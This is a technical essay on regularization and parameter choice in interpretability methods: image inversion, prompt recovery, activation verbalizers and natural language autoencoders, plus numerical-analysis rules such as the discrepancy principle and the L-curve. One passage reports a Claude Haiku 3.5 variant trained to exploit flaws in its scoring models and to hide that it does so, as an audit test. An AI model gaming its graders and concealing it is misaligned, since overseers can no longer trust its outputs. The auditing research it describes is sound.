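| Layer | $\lambda_V = 0.5$ | $\lambda_V = 5$ | $\lambda_V = 50$ |
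|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 10.0 | 20.2 | 40.8 |
| Third convolution | 14.5 | 14.4 | 25.6 |
| Fifth convolution | 12.6 | 15.4 | 25.7 |
| Last layer | 5.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 |

At the last layer, the weakest penalty produces the picture that best matches the code, but pictures made with a very weak penalty hardly resemble natural images. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore set the penalty weight to 50 for the last eight of the network's 20 layers, 5 for the middle ones and 0.5 for the first six. They chose these weights partly by eye, rather than by cross-validation on the error, because they wanted meaningful pictures.

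They infer that the network keeps only a sketch of the object, because the deepest reconstructions lack detail. But the smoothness penalty was 100 times stronger for those reconstructions than for the first layers, and it removes detail whether or not the network keeps it. The broad shapes are safer evidence. Reconstructions of a flamingo photograph from the last layers showed several flamingo parts at different positions and sizes. A smoothness penalty contains no information about flamingos, so those parts must have come from the code.

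### From smoothness to learned priors

A trained inverter doesn't have this safeguard. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to turn codes into images, and recovered colours and rough contours even from the predicted class probabilities. A network trained to minimize squared error learns to return the average of the images that fit a code, so it can produce a yellow banana even when the code contains only the information that a banana is present.

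Researchers met the same tradeoff when they looked for an image that makes a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible. *Feature Visualization* (2017) arranges the methods for this by how strongly they regularize:

| Restriction on the image | Typical result |
|---|---|
| None | Noise to which the unit responds strongly |
| Penalty on high frequencies | Less noise, but also weaker edges |
| Random shifts, rotations and rescaling during the search | Patterns that survive small changes |
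| Learned model of real images | The most photorealistic pictures |
| Only images from a dataset | Real photographs |

Blurring the image at every step belongs to the second row. It is equivalent to a ridge (squared) penalty with a separate $\lambda$ for each frequency, larger for higher frequencies. The paper warns that when the prior is a learned model, it may be unclear which parts of the picture come from the network and which from the prior.

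A single picture can also mislead by showing only one of many solutions. For one unit, the search produced what looked like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers searched for several images that differed from each other, some had no eyes, but all had a furry texture. The unit also responded to a real photograph of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

In 2021, Judy Borowski and colleagues tested whether such synthetic images help people predict a unit's behaviour. Participants chose which of two photographs would activate a unit more strongly. They were right 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images and 92% after seeing real photographs that activate the unit, compared with 50% for guessing. The synthetic images were therefore informative, but less so than the photographs they were meant to improve on. Most of this research has since moved to language models, where people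 usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

### Unique but not necessarily stable

Text can be recovered exactly under the right conditions. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token. For any two prompts, the squared distance between these states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. It is not zero everywhere, because some choice of weights gives the two prompts different states. Random starting weights therefore avoid a collision with probability one, and training preserves this because gradient descent cannot map a region of positive volume onto a set of volume zero.

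The SIPIT algorithm recovers the prompt one token at a time. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so once the earlier tokens are known, SIPIT tries candidates for the next one until the model produces a matching state. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token in 28 seconds on average, compared with 65 minutes when trying candidates in random order. An earlier gradient-based method recovered none of the prompts.

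SIPIT needs the model's weights and the states at every position of a layer. The theorem implies that the last state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work. SIPIT also searches only over real tokens, which strongly restricts the answer. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that language models are invertible only in this restricted sense. If the search may use arbitrary input vectors, it can match the output with an input that does not resemble the original, much like the unnatural pictures that a weak penalty produces.

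Even if every input has a unique hidden state, a small error in that state can prevent exact reconstruction. For example, with a vocabulary of ten words numbered 0 to 9, a three-word prompt can be encoded as a decimal, so that words 3, 1 and 4 become 0.314. Each prompt has its own number, but rounding to two decimals loses the last word.

According to Nikolaou and colleagues, SIPIT still succeeds if the error in each state is less than half the smallest distance between the states that two different next tokens would produce. Their injectivity theorem guarantees that this distance is positive, but not that it is large. They therefore compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. Hidden states usually grow with depth too, so this increase doesn't by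 itself mean that inversion becomes more stable.

Limited precision also means that some long prompts must share a hidden state. With 16 bits per number, the last state of GPT-2 Small can take at most $2^{12{,}288}$ values, but there are about $2^{15{,}992}$ prompts of the full 1,024 tokens. A sample of 100,000 prompts would almost certainly miss such collisions, and they hardly matter for short prompts. But they limit the paper's claim that when a probe or an inversion fails, the information cannot be missing. Even information that survives rounding may be encoded in differences too small for a probe or the model's later layers to use.

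SIPIT also recovered every token from models whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits, for 50 prompts of 10 tokens each. This tests its tolerance for noise only if the candidates' states came from the unrounded model, because otherwise the rounding affected the target state and the candidates' states equally.

### A decoder that fills the gaps

SIPIT checks every guess against the hidden state. A language model trained to describe hidden states in words usually has no such check. Its answer follows Bayes' rule, at least roughly:

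$$p(\text{text} \mid h) \propto p(h \mid \text{text})\; p(\text{text})$$

If several texts fit the state $h$ equally well, the choice between them depends on $p(\text{text})$, which the decoder learned in its own training. Suppose a state records that a passage is about a Korean king, but not which one. Ridge would leave the undetermined part near zero, but a language model may name a well-known king as confidently as it reports information the state does contain.

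Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much such descriptions depend on the decoder, or verbalizer. They studied Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into a prompt for an ordinary language model, and latent interpretation tuning (LIT), which trains a model to answer questions about hidden states. For Llama 3.1 8B, LIT correctly answered 64% of questions such as which currency a country uses, and Patchscopes answered 38%.

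As a control, they gave the same language model the original text and no hidden states, and it also scored 64%. They then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the hidden states and answered the questions from that imperfect reconstruction, again averaging 64%. Scores on these questions therefore cannot show that a verbalizer extracts anything from the hidden states beyond the input text.

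As a stricter control, they invented people with made-up countries, foods and sports, and taught these facts only to the model under study. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes. When they taught such facts only to the verbalizer, LIT gave the invented answers between 12% and 45% of the time. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so the lowest of these scores are near chance, but the highest probably is not.

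The zeros are less conclusive because the facts may have been hard to find in the hidden states by any method. In a larger version of the dataset, a linear probe on the model's hidden states identified the attributes only 18 to 38% of the time. A verbalizer's failure counts against it only if another method can read the same fact from the same state.

### Adding a reconstruction check

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) adds a check on the verbalizer's description of a hidden state. A second language model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow a close reconstruction.

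The reconstruction objective doesn't require readable text. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into gibberish while the reconstruction improved. The researchers prevented this with two forms of regularization. One was a warm start, in which both models first trained on summaries written by Claude, and the other was a penalty on moving too far from that starting point. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) emphasizes that these, not the reconstruction objective, keep the descriptions in fluent English.

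Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, changed only the text for the warm start. They trained one autoencoder on Claude's normal summaries and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false, both for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Warm-start text | Variance explained | True claims after warm start | True claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
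| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders reconstruct hidden states almost equally well, but one's descriptions contain about ten times as many true claims. Reconstruction quality is probably similar because even the false summaries usually quoted the last token correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached 0.67, so the rest of the description may add little to the reconstruction.

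The starting text doesn't fully determine the final descriptions. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary, training removed it within the first 100 of 780 steps. The descriptions have a length limit, and a sentence that is always the same takes up space without helping the reconstruction. Their experiments used one small model and little data. They note that Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 did better, even though it explained less of the variance: 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were true.

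### Which claims come from the hidden state

To test individual claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted them one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify any individual claim.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced each of the verbalizer's specific claims with a false alternative. In a public autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, only about 2% of the replacements clearly worsened the reconstruction. That figure is a lower bound, because a similar check detected even a topic known to be in the state only 28% of the time. Probes were about one-third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic, which suggests that many of the details the verbalizer supplied were not in the state.

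A claim that affects the reconstruction can still be false. In small artificial tasks with known content, Dingeto found that the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false wording carried information that only that reconstructor could use. Swapping in an independently trained reconstructor exposed the codes, cutting the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in Claude, where paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely worsened the reconstruction.

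Other controls change the hidden state and keep the rest fixed. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) swaps in another state but keeps the same list of candidate phrases, to check that the ranking depends on the state. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combines the states of three words in an analogy and checks whether the description of the combined state contains the fourth word. Verbalizing the combined state still produced the fourth word in analogies where verbalizing the third word alone never did. The fourth word was not in the input, so reconstructing the input text cannot explain this result.

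Knowledge from a model's training is harder to test. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a verbalizer that recovered secrets a model had learned in fine-tuning but never mentioned in conversation, and contrasts this with the results of Li and colleagues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a similar success with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in the models that score its answers, and to hide that it does so. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned these flaws, although its training text did not.

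However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights contained the secret too. The output of verbalizers for a later layer did not mention the scoring models. If those verbalizers started from the same copy, this suggests that the hidden states also affect the output. Starting the verbalizer from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would be a cleaner test.

### Better reconstruction and more false claims

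Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that it rose in three open models as reconstruction improved. By the end of training, the source text did not support 78 to 84% of the claims. This measure may be too harsh, since it also counts claims that correctly describe the model's predictions but that the text doesn't support.

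The descriptions nevertheless became more informative. As a control, Lek and colleagues asked a language model questions such as who had lent a book to whom, and gave it either the matching description or one for a nearly identical text with the opposite answer, so descriptions that conveyed only the general topic could not produce a difference. Early in training, the matching description typically made the correct answer 2 to 3 times as probable as the other did. A few hundred updates later, the factor was 3 to 11.

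They trace part of the problem to the reward, which depends only on the average of the states that fit a description. Suppose the possible states point left, right, up and down. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right still average to zero, so it earns no more reward than an empty description. Their alternative rewards a description for helping remove noise from a partly obscured state, which "horizontal" does. This change lowered the share of unsupported claims to between 61 and 73% with little change in usefulness, though they caution that other differences between the training runs may have contributed.

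The length of training also affects how much an autoencoder's descriptions reveal. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests whether descriptions reveal hidden knowledge, a misleading hint that influenced the model, or a fabrication the model did not admit. Scores on every test improved early in training, but longer training lowered some of them. The paper also reports higher scores from extensions to the method, some that let the autoencoder use several layers and positions and others that reduce the number of false claims.

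## What numerical analysis offers for choosing the parameter

In most of these cases, researchers tried several values of the parameter and kept the one that scored best on accuracy, reconstruction error or the success of an edit. Numerical analysts have faced the same choice for decades, often without such a score. For example, a geophysicist who infers rock layers from seismic recordings can't alter the layers and see how the recordings change. The rules numerical analysts developed need only the data and sometimes an estimate of its error. Each rule assumes something about that error, and hidden states don't always satisfy the assumption.

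### The Picard condition

The plain inverse divides each data coefficient $u_i \cdot b$ by the singular value $s_i$. The discrete Picard condition, as Hansen states it in *The L-curve and its use in the numerical treatment of inverse problems*, requires the noise-free coefficients to shrink faster than the singular values. If it holds, the terms $|u_i \cdot b|/s_i$ shrink as $i$ increases, so a filter that removes the last ones loses little.

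White noise has the same expected size in every direction, so it violates the condition. The coefficients of noisy data fall until they reach the noise level and then stay there. The singular values keep falling, and the ratios start to climb. A Picard plot shows all three quantities for each direction. For the example with three directions, they are:

| Direction | Singular value | Coefficient | Coefficient without noise | Ratio |
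|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.05 | 10 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 6 |

The third coefficient is about as large as the noise (0.05), so the plot suggests keeping two directions. The example also narrowly fails the condition, because its noise-free coefficients fall at the same rate as the singular values and the condition requires them to fall faster. Hansen and O'Leary (1993), in *The Use of the L-Curve in the Regularization of Discrete Ill-Posed Problems*, built a test problem of this kind and found it harder to solve than one that met the condition.

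The same plot works for a probe, with the hidden states $H$ as the matrix and the property values $y$ as the data. In the earlier regression example with 8,000 prompts, converting covariances to coefficients ($\mathrm{cov}_{vf}\sqrt{n}/\sigma_v$) gives 0.98 for the noise direction and 22.4 for the real one. An unrelated target with a standard deviation of 1 would give about 1, so the plot identifies the noise direction even though its unpenalized weight is nine times the real one's.

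The Picard condition does not seem to be widely used in research on language models' hidden states, although checking it takes only one singular value decomposition. The check is less conclusive when labels are exact. In the small transformer that Emneby and colleagues studied, the coefficients along directions with small singular values may be small but genuine. A Picard plot would show the ratios of these coefficients to the singular values rising sharply, but it could not establish that the coefficients were noise.

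### Three rules that return a number

Morozov's discrepancy principle starts from the fact that even the true solution does not fit noisy data exactly. It misses them by the length of the noise, $\delta$, so a closer fit than that means fitting noise. The rule takes the strongest regularization that still satisfies

$$\|Ax - b\| \leq \tau\delta$$

with $\tau$ slightly above 1. In the example $\delta$ is 0.087. The rank-1 solution misses the data by 0.95 and the rank-2 solution by 0.06, so the rule picks rank 2. For ridge, it picks a penalty of about 0.07, which shrinks the second component to 0.89 although the truth is 1. Hansen and O'Leary call it generally accepted that this rule "oversmooths". It also requires knowing $\delta$.

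The L-curve method doesn't require knowing the noise level. It plots the length of the solution against the length of the residual $Ax - b$, both on logarithmic scales, for every value of the parameter. As regularization decreases, the residual at first shrinks a lot while the solution barely grows, but eventually the solution grows quickly with almost no improvement in fit. The method picks the parameter at the corner between these two regimes, which Hansen and O'Leary define as the point of greatest curvature. The logarithmic scales are essential because, on ordinary scales with both lengths squared, the slope of the ridge curve is $-1/\lambda$ whatever the data.

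In the example, going from rank 1 to rank 2 cuts the residual from 0.95 to 0.06 and lengthens the solution from 1.0 to 1.4. Going to rank 3 removes the last 0.06 but lengthens the solution to 6.2, so the corner is at rank 2. On the ridge curve, the corner is near $\lambda = 0.004$.

Generalized cross-validation is a variant of leave-one-out, which many researchers already use to tune ridge probes. Leave-one-out doesn't require refitting, because the error in predicting example $j$ from all the others is $e_j/(1-a_{jj})$, where $e_j$ is the example's ordinary residual and $a_{jj}$ is how much its fitted value changes per unit change in its own data value.

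The result depends on the coordinates, though, and the worked example shows how badly this can turn out. Each of its equations contains a single unknown. Without the third equation, nothing is left to estimate $x_3$, so ridge sets it to zero and misses by the full 0.06. The same happens to the other two equations, so every penalty gets the same score. Golub, Heath and Wahba (1979), in *Generalized Cross-Validation as a Method for Choosing a Good Ridge Parameter*, made the score independent of rotations. This amounts to replacing each $a_{jj}$ by the average of them all. Apart from a constant, the quantity to minimize is then

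$$\frac{\|Ax-b\|^2}{\left(m - \sum_i \varphi_i\right)^2}$$

where $m$ is the number of data values and $\varphi_i$ are the filter factors. Rank 2 scores 0.0036 and rank 1 scores 0.227. Rank 3 gives zero divided by zero, so the rule can't assess the plain inverse at all.

| Rule | Rank | Ridge penalty | Ridge solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy principle | 2 | 0.07 | (1.004, 0.888, 0.009) |
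| L-curve | 2 | 0.004 | (1.005, 0.946, 0.146) |
| Generalized cross-validation | 2 | 0.004 | (1.005, 0.946, 0.146) |

All three rules choose rank 2 and miss the third component, whose true value is 1. This is nearly unavoidable because the noise in that component is five times the signal. The agreement on $\lambda = 0.004$ is also less reliable than it looks, because the cross-validation score varies by less than 1% between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, while the estimate of the third component falls from 6 to 0.06.

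Hansen and O'Leary often found such flat minima. They solved two imaging problems with 64 unknowns, each with 200 random errors of different sizes. The L-curve rarely gave a bad penalty, while cross-validation did quite often. Hansen adds that when cross-validation works, its penalty is usually very close to the best one.

The L-curve can choose too weak a penalty when the solution lies almost entirely in the few strongest directions. In one of Hansen's tests, the best penalty kept about four components and the L-curve's penalty kept ten. The extra components were mostly noise, but they were too small to lengthen the solution noticeably, so the corner appeared only after they had been included. A probe whose true direction lies within the top few principal components could have the same problem.

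*A numerical comparison of some heuristic stopping rules for nonlinear Landweber iteration* (2022) tested rules of this kind on several nonlinear problems and found that none was best overall. Its authors doubt that a single rule could suit all such problems.

### Bakushinskii's result

The L-curve and cross-validation choose the parameter without using the noise level. Bakushinskii (1984), in *Remarks on the choice of regularization parameter from quasioptimality and relation tests*, showed that no such rule can guarantee convergence in the worst case when the problem is ill-posed. If a rule uses only the data, and its solutions converge to the true one as the noise shrinks, whatever form the noise takes, then the inverse is continuous and the problem is not ill-posed.

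The lecture notes *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) give the proof in two steps. First, exact data are a possible outcome at every noise level, so the rule must return the exact solution for them. Second, if a sequence of exact data sets approaches another exact data set $b$, its members are also noisy versions of $b$ with less and less noise, so the rule's solutions for them must approach the solution for $b$. Together, the two steps imply that nearby exact data have nearby exact solutions, which is continuity.

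The worked example shows the difficulty. The data $(10, 1, 0.06)$ could come from the solution $(1, 1, 6)$ with no noise, or from $(1, 1, 1)$ with noise of 0.05 in the third direction. A rule that uses only the data must give the same parameter value in both cases.

Strictly, the theorem applies to infinite-dimensional problems. According to the lecture notes, rules may still exist for finite-dimensional problems, such as very ill-conditioned linear systems, but they must depend on the dimension. Hidden states are finite-dimensional, so the theorem doesn't exclude a rule for them, but the ambiguity in the example remains.

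Random noise offers a better way out, because it seldom looks like exact data for some other solution. It usually spreads over all directions, including many where a reasonable solution would contribute almost nothing. *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskii veto* (2010) disproved the common belief that the result carries over to random noise in general. Jahn (2022), in *Noise level free regularisation of general linear inverse problems*, then proved that a rule without a noise level works for any white noise. Its core is to choose the rank $k$ that minimizes

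$$\frac{1}{s_k}\sqrt{\sum_{j=k}^{m}(u_j \cdot b)^2}$$

In the example this gives 1.01, 0.95 and 6.0, which again selects rank 2. (Jahn allows only ranks up to $m/2$ so that enough directions remain to estimate the noise, and three directions are too few for that.) The solution converges in probability, meaning that the probability of a large error approaches zero as the noise shrinks. The average squared error need not converge, and Jahn gives a case where it grows without limit because rare bad draws produce very large errors.

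Another approach is to estimate the noise level. Harrach, Jahn and Potthast (2018), in *Beyond the Bakushinskii veto*, assume that someone can measure the data several times, with independent and unbiased errors. They average the $n$ measurements, estimate the error of the average from their spread, and use it as $\delta$ in the discrepancy principle:

$$\delta_{\text{est}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^n \|b_i - \bar b\|^2}$$

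This also converges in probability. The remaining danger is that a sample happens to make the error look small, so they suggest a lower limit on the penalty.

Using a wrong estimate of the noise level can be worse than using no estimate. *A noise-level-free parameter-choice rule for iterated Lavrentiev regularization* (2026) reports tests in which rules that relied on an underestimated noise level ran for too many iterations, while a rule that did not use the noise level adapted.

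### What counts as noise when activations repeat exactly

A network produces the same hidden state every time it processes the same prompt, so repeated measurements of that state would not vary. The error in a reading has another source, and there are at least three candidates.

One source of error is the choice of prompts, since a different sample of sentences gives a different probe. This error behaves like ordinary noise, so the approach of Harrach and colleagues suits it well, with batches of prompts in place of repeated measurements. Suppose eight batches give covariances between one direction and the target that vary with a standard deviation of 0.02. Their average is then uncertain by about $0.02/\sqrt{8} = 0.007$, and an average covariance of 0.005 could easily be due to chance. The theory, however, treats the matrix as known, while a new batch of prompts also changes $H$. This problem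 is clearest in the average of eight Jacobians that Hernandez and colleagues inverted, where the matrix itself is the uncertain part. Hansen and O'Leary mention a generalized discrepancy principle that allows for errors in the matrix.

Nonlinearity is another source of error. More prompts of the same kind don't remove it, but researchers can often measure it by running the network. For the relations that Hernandez and colleagues studied, researchers could compute the true output state $F(s)$ for new subjects and compare it with the linear approximation. The typical difference would serve as $\delta$ in the discrepancy principle, which would then add singular directions only until $W\,\Delta s$ matched the desired change to within that error. The resulting rank would be worth comparing with the one that Hernandez and colleagues found by testing edits.

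For a probe trained on human labels, part of the error level may be known in advance. Suppose the labels are coded as $+1$ and $-1$, and 5% of them are wrong. Each wrong label is off by 2, so the average squared error is $0.05 \times 4 = 0.2$. For 1,000 statements, the squared errors add up to 200, which gives $\delta = \sqrt{200} \approx 14$. But this leaves out whatever a linear formula misses, so it underestimates the total error, and the discrepancy principle would choose too weak a penalty.

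Omitted variables are the hardest case. If the true statements in a training set tend to be about better-known subjects than the false ones, a probe for truth will partly pick up how familiar the subject is. This error is systematic, so collecting more statements in the same way does not reduce it.

### Correlated and systematic errors

Generalized cross-validation assumes independent errors of equal variance. Hansen and O'Leary broke this assumption by slightly smoothing the matrix and the data, which left errors mainly in the strong directions. Cross-validation then "completely failed" and selected a penalty near the computer's rounding error. Roughly speaking, the method estimates the noise from what remains in the weak directions, so when those contain almost no error, it treats errors elsewhere as signal. The L-curve still had a clear corner, and in the case they show, the penalty at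 that corner gave the smallest possible error.

Correlation between examples also makes leave-one-out scores misleading. Researchers often take hidden states from many tokens of the same text, and neighbouring tokens have similar states and often the same label. In the extreme case where every example occurs twice, leaving one out still leaves its copy in the training data, so a probe that had only memorized its examples would score very well. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (2024) shows that the ordinary generalized cross-validation score mispredicts the error on new data when samples are correlated, and derives a corrected score that predicts it accurately. A simpler precaution is to leave out whole texts instead of single tokens.

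None of the rules detects an omitted variable whose effect the hidden states can predict. Suppose the data in the worked example have no random noise but contain an extra contribution of $(1, 0.5, 0.005)$, exactly what a solution of $(0.1, 0.5, 0.5)$ would produce. The data become $(11, 1.5, 0.015)$, and the plain inverse returns $(1.1, 1.5, 1.5)$ with no residual. The ratios in the Picard plot are also 1.1, 1.5 and 1.5, so the plot doesn't reveal the error. Even given the exact length of the error, 1.12, the discrepancy principle picks rank 2 and returns $(1.1, 1.5, 0)$, with the second component still 50% too large. Bakushinskii's proof uses the same kind of error, one that is itself exact data for another solution.

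| Error | Discrepancy principle | L-curve | Generalized cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, equal in all directions | Works if $\delta$ is known, but oversmooths | Usually works | Often works, sometimes has a flat minimum |
| Correlated | Works if $\delta$ is known | Usually keeps its corner | Can fail completely |
| Omitted variable that hidden states predict | Fails | Fails | Fails |

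Only different data or an intervention can reveal the error in the last row. In the example about truth, researchers could balance the statements so that those about familiar subjects are false as often as they are true.

### Good predictions from a wrong direction

Cross-validation can also work as intended and still choose a penalty that gives a poor direction, because it selects for predictive accuracy. As with the regression probes, the weights can be far off along directions where the activations vary little, with hardly any effect on the predictions. Choosing the penalty by Bayesian evidence has the same limitation, but choosing it by intervention avoids the problem.

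The two-channel brain decoder had the same problem, since its most accurate weights pointed mainly to the channel without the signal. Kia and Passerini proposed to measure the interpretability of such weights directly. They refit the decoder on 50 bootstrap samples, which are random draws from the training data with replacement, and average the cosine between the resulting weights and the true direction. Then they choose the penalty that maximizes the mean of this number and the accuracy, provided that accuracy is above a threshold:

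| Lasso penalty | Accuracy | Cosine with the true direction | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.988 | 0.448 | 0.718 |
| 100 | 0.984 | 0.585 | 0.784 |
| 250 | 0.931 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| 500 | 0.929 | 1.000 | 0.965 |

Accuracy alone selects a penalty of 10, while the combined score selects 500 or more. But the combined score requires the true direction, which is what the decoder is meant to find. Kia and Passerini acknowledge this and suggest approximating it with heuristics suited to the type of recording. The equal weighting matters little in this example, since accuracy varies by only 0.06 and the cosine by more than 0.5. The idea of scoring the direction separately from the predictions carries over to networks. Researchers can edit a network, so they can use the success of an edit in place of the true direction.

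### Resolution matrices

Even without noise, a regularized method returns a blurred version of the true solution. Hansen's textbook *Rank-Deficient and Discrete Ill-Posed Problems* lists the resolution matrix, which describes this blur, among the main tools for such problems, next to filter factors and the L-curve. In the notation used here it is

$$R = \sum_i \varphi_i\, v_i v_i^T, \qquad x_{\text{filt}} = R\,x_{\text{true}} + \text{filtered noise}$$

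A perfect method would have the identity matrix as $R$. Multiplying $R$ by any direction gives what the method would return if that direction were the true solution.

This matters because the features that interest researchers seldom coincide with singular directions. Suppose two features in the worked example point along $p = (0, 1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $q = (0, 1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. They are perpendicular, so they seem easy to tell apart. At rank 2 the method drops the third coordinate, and

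$$Rp = Rq = \frac{(0, 1, 0)}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{p + q}{2}$$

The method reports $p$ and $q$ at half strength each whether only $p$ or only $q$ is present. More data would not change this, even if the data were noise-free. A researcher who looked only at the filter factors would know that the third direction was missing, but might not realize that the method had merged two features.

For ridge probes, $R = (H^TH + \lambda I)^{-1}H^TH$. It depends on the prompts and the penalty but not on the labels, so researchers can compute it before they fit anything. The sum of its diagonal entries equals the sum of the filter factors, which is the number of directions the method effectively uses. For the inverse that Chanin, Hunter and Camburu truncated at rank 192 in a space of 4,096 dimensions, $R$ projects onto 192 directions, so a random vector would keep about 4.7% of its squared length. Researchers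 can calculate whether any two concepts, such as "located in France" and "located in Belgium", remain distinct after that projection.

A finding can be false even when the resolution matrix is good. Calculating the matrix assumes that the linear model holds, and the result doesn't show whether the network uses the direction.

### Stability under resampling

Refitting on different prompts, as Gao and colleagues did for logistic probes, shows how much a direction depends on the sample. This test detects invented content better than erased content. Redrawing the noise in the worked example many times, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each direction, makes the plain inverse's third component vary with a standard deviation of 5, which is an obvious warning. The rank-2 solution sets that component to exactly zero every time, so the test doesn't reveal that the value is wrong.

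The resampling method also affects how stable a probe looks. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so 6,400 prompts leave about 4,050, just below the 4,096 weights of a probe on Llama-2-7B. An unpenalized fit is least stable when the number of distinct examples nearly equals the number of weights, so the bootstrap would make such a probe look less stable than it is. Leaving out a tenth of the prompts at a time avoids this. As with cross-validation, researchers should resample whole texts if they take several tokens from each.

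Resampling from one collection also can't reveal an error that the whole collection shares, so a second collection of a different kind is often more informative than a hundred resamples of the first. For example, the lenses that He and colleagues fitted on different English texts mostly agreed with each other but disagreed with lenses fitted on Chinese text.

### A reporting procedure

Doctors who look at a reconstructed scan need to know that an abnormality is physical and not a phantom that the method produced, as Melnyk and Neumayer (2026), in *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems*, point out. Readers of an interpretability paper need the same assurance. For a linear probe, lens or inverse, six items would give them most of what they need to judge it:

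1. **Spectrum.** Plot the singular values of the matrix that the method inverts. State its size, the numerical precision, any centring, standardizing or whitening, and how many directions survive the cutoff.
2. **Picard plot.** Add the data coefficients and their ratios to the singular values, with error bars from separate batches of prompts. Mark where the coefficients reach the noise level.
3. **Sweep.** Vary the penalty or rank until the result stops changing at both ends. Show how the direction turns as well as how the score changes, and mark the values that different rules select. If the finding holds at one rule's value and not at another's, say so.
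4. **Resolution.** Report the sum of the filter factors. Multiply the resolution matrix by the direction of interest and by the likeliest alternatives, to check that the method could have told them apart.
5. **Control.** Repeat the procedure with shuffled labels or an untrained network, and tune the penalty afresh each time. Refit on a different kind of text, balanced for the most plausible omitted variable.
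6. **Intervention.** Edit the network along the direction and measure the effect on the output. Choose the penalty on one set of inputs and report the effect on another.

The first four items take little computation. For a ridge probe, one singular value decomposition of $H$ is enough to compute all four, because changing the penalty changes only the filter factors. The last two take more computation, but only they can reveal an omitted variable.

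The procedure needs changes for methods without a fixed matrix. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions, so it has no single spectrum or resolution matrix, and the sweep has to cover the sparsity level, the dictionary size and the random seed. For methods that stop training early, the number of steps replaces the penalty, and the discrepancy principle can still work. Jahn and Jin (2024) proved in *Early Stopping of Untrained Convolutional Neural Networks* that it gives a good stopping point when a network reconstructs an image from blurred or incomplete data, if the network is wide enough and the noise level is known. A lens trained for a fixed 250 steps has no comparable justification, so a paper that uses one could at least report how the readings change at 100 and 1,000 steps.
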